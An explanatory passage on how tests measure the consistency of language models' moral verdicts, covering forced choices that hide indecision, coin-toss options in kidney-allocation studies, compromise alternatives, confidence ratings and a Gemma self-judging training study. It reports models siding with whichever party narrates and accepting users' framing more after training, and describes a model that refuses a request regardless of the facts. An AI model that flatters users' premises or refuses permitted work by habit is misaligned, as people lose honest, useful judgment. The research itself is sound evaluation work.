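Verdicts on hard cases may also vary because most moral tests don't let a model decline to judge, so a model that would have answered "undecided" has to answer something else. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva stopped requiring one of five fixed verdicts, models declined to judge in about a fifth of their answers.

### What a forced choice does to indecision

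A model might select X in 30% of runs, Y in 10% and "undecided" in the other 60%. If the prompt permits only X or Y, the verdict rate depends on what the model does in the runs where it would have been undecided.

| Verdict in the undecided runs | Rate of X when X comes first | Rate of X when Y comes first |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y equally often | 60% | 60% |
| X three times as often as Y | 75% | 75% |
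| Whichever option comes first | 90% | 30% |

The model is equally undecided in all three rows, but the top row looks like a close split, the middle row like a moderate preference and the bottom row like an order bias. More runs of the two-option prompt would only measure these rates more precisely.

The softmax formula gives this 3:1 split for a one-token answer if removing "undecided" doesn't change the scores of X and Y. At temperature zero, that model would always answer "undecided" if the prompt allowed it and X if it didn't.

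Some researchers rule out indecision on purpose. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) instructed four models to take a clear stance and avoid neutrality. One scenario asks whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each model answered every scenario six times, and the paper reports that all four were generally consistent, with OpenAI's o3 varying the most. Six runs are few, since a model that favors one answer 90% of the time would still have a 53% chance of giving it in all six. We also can't tell from the results how many of these stances the models would have taken if neutrality had been allowed.

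### A coin toss as a third option

To test indecision directly, Dickerson and colleagues repeated their 14 choices between two kidney patients and added flipping a coin as a third option. Each model answered all 14 in one conversation, so its earlier answers remained in context, just as the human participants could remember theirs.

People chose the coin at a fairly even rate across the 14 choices. Models chose it very rarely, and significantly less often than people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than any other model, but still much less often than people did. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

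"Flip a coin" is only one way to express indecision, and a model might avoid it because tossing a coin over a patient's life sounds callous. Dickerson and colleagues therefore tried four other wordings:

- Both patients deserve the kidney.
- Neither patient deserves the kidney.
- Both patients are too similar.
- I need more information.

In a 2021 study, McElfresh and colleagues modeled how people become undecided about which of two patients should get a kidney. On a difference-based account, people are undecided when the patients' claims are too close. On a desirability-based account, they are undecided when both patients deserve the kidney or when neither does.

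The two accounts can disagree about the same pair of patients. In a simplified version, each patient's claim has a strength between 0 and 1, a gap below 0.1 is too small to decide on, and a patient whose claim is above 0.6 deserves the kidney. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.7, the difference-based account predicts a decision because the gap is large enough, but the desirability-based account predicts indecision because both patients deserve the kidney. With strengths of 0.62 and 0.58, the difference-based account predicts indecision because the gap is too small, while the desirability-based account predicts a decision because only the first patient deserves the kidney.

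In a forced choice, a steady verdict can completely hide the indecision of someone who thinks both options have strong claims. Someone who thinks both patients deserve the kidney, with claims of 0.9 and 0.7, might give it to the same patient every time and still find the choice terrible. Someone torn between claims of 0.62 and 0.58 might well answer differently on different days.

Models rarely chose the indecision option under any of its four wordings, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did. Removing the conversation history made a small difference for three other models. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the coin in two comparisons where the patients differed only in how much they drank, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 each always chose it in one such comparison. Those answers had zero entropy although they were undecided, so in a test that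 allows indecision, a model can give the same answer on every run and still be undecided.

Raising the temperature did not produce credible indecision either. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin, but they also wrote a lot of gibberish, and the researchers resampled until a clear decision appeared.

### Teaching a model when to hesitate

The same researchers then fine-tuned four open models on human decisions. The data came from 132 people who had each judged 40 different pairs of patients, with the coin available. The researchers trained the models on each person's first 30 decisions and tested them on the last 10.

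Before training, the models never chose the coin and correctly predicted 41% to 46% of the test decisions. Afterward, they chose it often, and their accuracy rose to 56% to 66%. A decision tree, a much simpler method, reached 64% on the same data.

The models had learned to give undecided answers, but more than 60% of those answers were on pairs where the person had made a choice. The models also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had been undecided.

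Those error rates may be less bad than they sound. If people had chosen the coin in 30% of cases with no pattern, even a model that matched their rate exactly would be wrong in 70% of its undecided answers. Each test decision also came from one person, and even perfect knowledge of how often people hesitate over a pair would not show whether that person would hesitate. A fairer test would be to predict the share of people who are undecided about each pair, which requires many people to judge the same pairs.

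Showing a model 20 of one person's decisions in the prompt, without training, barely helped it predict that person's other 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 47% to 54% with the coin available, while GPT-4o fell from 48% to 44%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 71%, so the examples contained information the models did not use.

### Options beyond the binary

A model's verdicts may also be split because the test leaves out the option it would choose. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two alternatives to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. About half of the dilemmas came from film plots, and the rest described conflicts an AI system might face.

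One alternative was a compromise, which keeps a central aim from each side. At the chemical site, this might mean waiting one hour for legal review and then intervening. The other was a reframed option, which changes the conflict by bringing in a new principle, a new party or a different time scale. This might mean alerting the public regulator, who has the authority to order a shutdown.

Five people judged each dilemma, and the most common answer counted as the human choice. Fifteen models judged the same dilemmas using five prompt templates, and a majority vote across the templates determined each model's choice. Compromises and reframed options together made up about 61% of the human choices and 60% of the models' choices, and compromises were usually the more popular of the two.

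The close match hides a large difference. People had written the alternatives for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 had written them for the other 143.

| | Chose an alternative written by people | Chose an alternative written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The models may favor the way other models write, or GPT-5's alternatives may have been more specific. No dilemma had both kinds of alternatives, so the comparison can't identify the cause. Either way, how often a model chooses an option beyond the original two depends heavily on who wrote the extra ones.

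It also depends on the prompt. The original prompt had models consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. The last criterion favors compromises almost by definition. Choi and colleagues repeated the test on 12 models with other criteria. The averages below are calculated from their results for each model.

| Criteria in the prompt | Average share choosing an alternative | Range across models |
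|---|---|---|
| Ethical, feasible and resolves the conflict | 58% | 47–66% |
| None (neutral wording) | 49% | 39–64% |
| Ethical | 52% | 41–69% |
| Ethical and feasible | 57% | 47–68% |
| Resolves the conflict | 60% | 50–69% |

All 12 models chose an alternative less often under the neutral wording. Their average of 49% is about what random choice would give, because two of the four options were alternatives, so the neutral results do not support a general preference among models for alternatives to the binary choice. The individual models were not choosing at random, since Gemini 2.5 Flash still took an alternative 64% of the time and Qwen 3.5 only 39%.

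Choosing a compromise is also different from being undecided. A model that always answers "wait one hour, then intervene" has a definite verdict, and its divided answers to the two-option question would have come from the lack of that option. Choi and colleagues could not test this, because most of their models ran at temperature zero and the majority vote removed the remaining variation. A direct test would run both versions of the question many times and check whether the model chooses a compromise in the same cases where its two-option verdicts are divided.

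Such a test should not compare entropies directly, because adding an option raises the maximum possible entropy. Suppose a model splits 50/50 between two options, then chooses a compromise in 70% of runs and each original option in 15% once the compromise is added. The model has become more settled in the ordinary sense, but its entropy has risen from 1 bit to 1.18 because the maximum is now 1.58 bits.

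### Graded answers and stated confidence

A rating scale also lets a model avoid a forced choice, because it can give the same middle rating on every run. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, 19 model configurations each gave ten ratings per condition. The median share of ratings that matched a model's most common one ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. The paper compares this with a chance level of 20% on a five-point scale. But with only ten answers, a random model's most common rating would make up about 38% of them on average, so the models exceeded chance by less than the comparison suggests.

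How consistently a model repeats a rating is different from how extreme the rating is. *Beyond Sycophancy* measured the probability each of eight models gave its most likely rating on a seven-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it a probability of 0.98, yet its ratings were spread evenly over the seven positions, including the moderate ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest probability, about 0.69, but chose the ends of the scale more than any other model. In a two-option test, both DeepSeek's extreme but inconsistent ratings and a consistent middle rating could produce divided verdicts.

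None of these measures uses the model's own statement of how sure it is. Comparisons of stated confidence with verdict rates on the same moral cases are hard to find, so it is largely unknown whether models say they are uncertain where their verdicts vary. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) comes close to such a comparison. All 31 of the model's responses to moral prompts included a numerical confidence rating, and the paper discusses lower ratings and more answers without a definite choice on prompts that named identity groups. However, the model answered each prompt only once, so its ratings can't be compared with verdict rates. Some answers coded as having no clear recommendation also included a strong case for intervening under one ethical framework, so a missing recommendation does not always mean doubt.

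Confidence questions written for factual tests are ambiguous when applied to moral cases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its previous answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct, in ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For a moral case, "correct" could mean right, popular or likely to match the model's next answer. A model might have a credence of 0.6 in X, always select X and expect most people to disagree. It should then report 60% if "correct" means right, less than 50% if it means popular and 100% if it means likely to match its next answer.

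A researcher should therefore ask these as three separate questions, in fresh conversations and with several wordings. A model can reasonably select an option despite stating less than 50% confidence in it if wrongly rejecting that option would be much worse than wrongly selecting it.

### Training a model on its own judgments of argument quality

Developers can also reduce variation through training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemma-4 model with 4.5 billion effective parameters to argue better, in the hope that it would also judge better. Training worked as follows:

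1. The model received one of 156 dilemmas from classic novels and instructions to resolve it through one of five ethical frameworks, which made 780 prompts in total.
2. It wrote eight answers to each prompt.
3. The same model compared the arguments in all 28 pairs of answers, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. A statistical formula converted the comparisons into a strength for each answer.
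5. Training made an answer more likely if its strength, after a penalty for length, exceeded the average of the other seven, and less likely if it fell below.

With sᵢ and sⱼ as the strengths of two answers, the formula is

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν exp(sⱼ)),

where ν is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. If two answers are equally strong and ν is 2, each wins a third of the time and they tie a third of the time. Nothing in the reward checks whether the recommended action is right.

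The training changed how the model wrote. Between its first and second passes through the dilemmas, "must" and "should" became 24% to 49% more common, depending on the framework, and "because" became rarer. Visible answers grew from 780 words to 1,078, while the reasoning before them shrank from 392 words to 265.

The researchers then tested the model on Scherrer and colleagues' MoralChoice cases, 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice, and 709 fables with a reference moral. For comparison, they gave the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either at random or to counter the faults under test.

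| | Untrained | Trained | Four random examples | Four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order flips, hard cases | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Order flips, clear cases | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Hard cases recognized as ambiguous | 16.0% | 19.1% | 30.3% | 22.1% |
| Clear cases called irresolvable (of 587) | 5 | 3 | 103 | 32 |
| Sides with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
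| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Accuracy on fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

Training reduced order flips, and so did four chosen examples, with fewer resources. The other rows are less encouraging. When each party told the same story in turn, the trained model sided with the narrator both times about as often as before. It accepted the premises of a question slightly more often, and it chose the right moral for fewer fables.

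Training could have produced the whole fall in order flips by strengthening the model's existing preferences, without reducing its order bias. The tests used a temperature of 0.7, and the study reports no repeated runs in the same order. A model with no order bias would flip in 14.3% of pairs if it chose one option 92% of the time, and in 6.6% if it chose one option 97% of the time.

The improvement also did not extend to the model's other role, judging pairs of human-written arguments. Swapping the order of the arguments reversed its choice in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterward.

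After training, the model still recognized ambiguity in 19.1% of hard cases and called only 0.5% of clear ones irresolvable, so its expressions of doubt matched the independent labels slightly better than before. The random examples made the match worse. They nearly doubled recognition on hard cases, to 30.3%, but also led the model to call 17.5% of clear cases irresolvable. An evaluator who counted only expressions of doubt on hard cases would have rated the random examples above training.

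How often the model accepted the user's framing is uncertain. The evaluated model scored its own answers, and a larger Gemma model that had not taken part in the training gave very different rates, 54.3% before and 58.6% after. Acceptance rose under both judges. The study also used one model size and trained each configuration once. Two variants, which changed the source of the dilemmas or also trained the hidden reasoning, had similar order flips and sided with the narrator more often, which makes a fluke in a single training run less likely.

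De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the easiest premise available, which is the one in the user's question. They have not tested whether models accept the user's framing more often as they become more decisive during training.

### What training for consistency can remove

According to the fixed-credence argument, an uncertain agent can give the same verdict every time, so removing random variation need not make its choices worse. But in the Reddit experiment, the entropy of repeated verdicts helped predict which ones an edit would flip. If training moves almost every verdict rate close to 0% or 100%, researchers lose that information, even if the verdicts are no better justified.

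Most hedges disappeared from the Gemma model's advice after training, and users lose information when that happens. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that some uncertainty about norms is worth keeping, because human values change and social norms conflict. It also reports that models convey uncertainty poorly, both in hedging language and in confidence scores. A model could keep its uncertainty about norms and still give steady verdicts, but only if it has another reliable way to express that uncertainty.

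### Checking a steady verdict

A steady verdict can come from a settled judgment, a fixed bias or suppressed doubt. If, after training, a model declines to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer in 99 of 100 runs, any of the three could be the reason.

If the judgment is settled, a change in the relevant facts should be able to reverse it. An evaluator could change the case so that the upgrade is free and clearly useful to her, then check whether the model recommends it. A model that still declines has probably learned to refuse this kind of request whatever the facts.

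Detecting a fixed bias requires changing the prompt so that the facts stay the same but the bias favors the opposite verdict. A model that answers "no" out of habit, for example, will still say "no" when the question is reworded so that "no" means recommending the upgrade. The change has to target the particular bias being tested. Reversing the order of the options made the trained Gemma model look reliable, but retelling each story from the other party's side showed that the model often supported whoever was telling the story.

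Both of these checks can miss suppressed doubt, because an uncertain model may respond sensibly to the facts and have no bias toward a word or a speaker. To detect it, an evaluator could let the model answer "undecided" or hand the case to a colleague, ask how confident it is, and repeatedly put the original question to the version from before consistency training. If the earlier version's verdicts split 60/40 and the trained version's split 99/1, but the trained version still reports 60% confidence, training has probably made the verdict more consistent without removing the doubt.

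A model that never chooses the undecided option gives only weak evidence of conviction, because most models in the kidney study ignored that option even on choices that divided people. Comparing the model with its earlier version would be more informative, but developers seldom release earlier versions of commercial models, so outside evaluators usually can't make that comparison.
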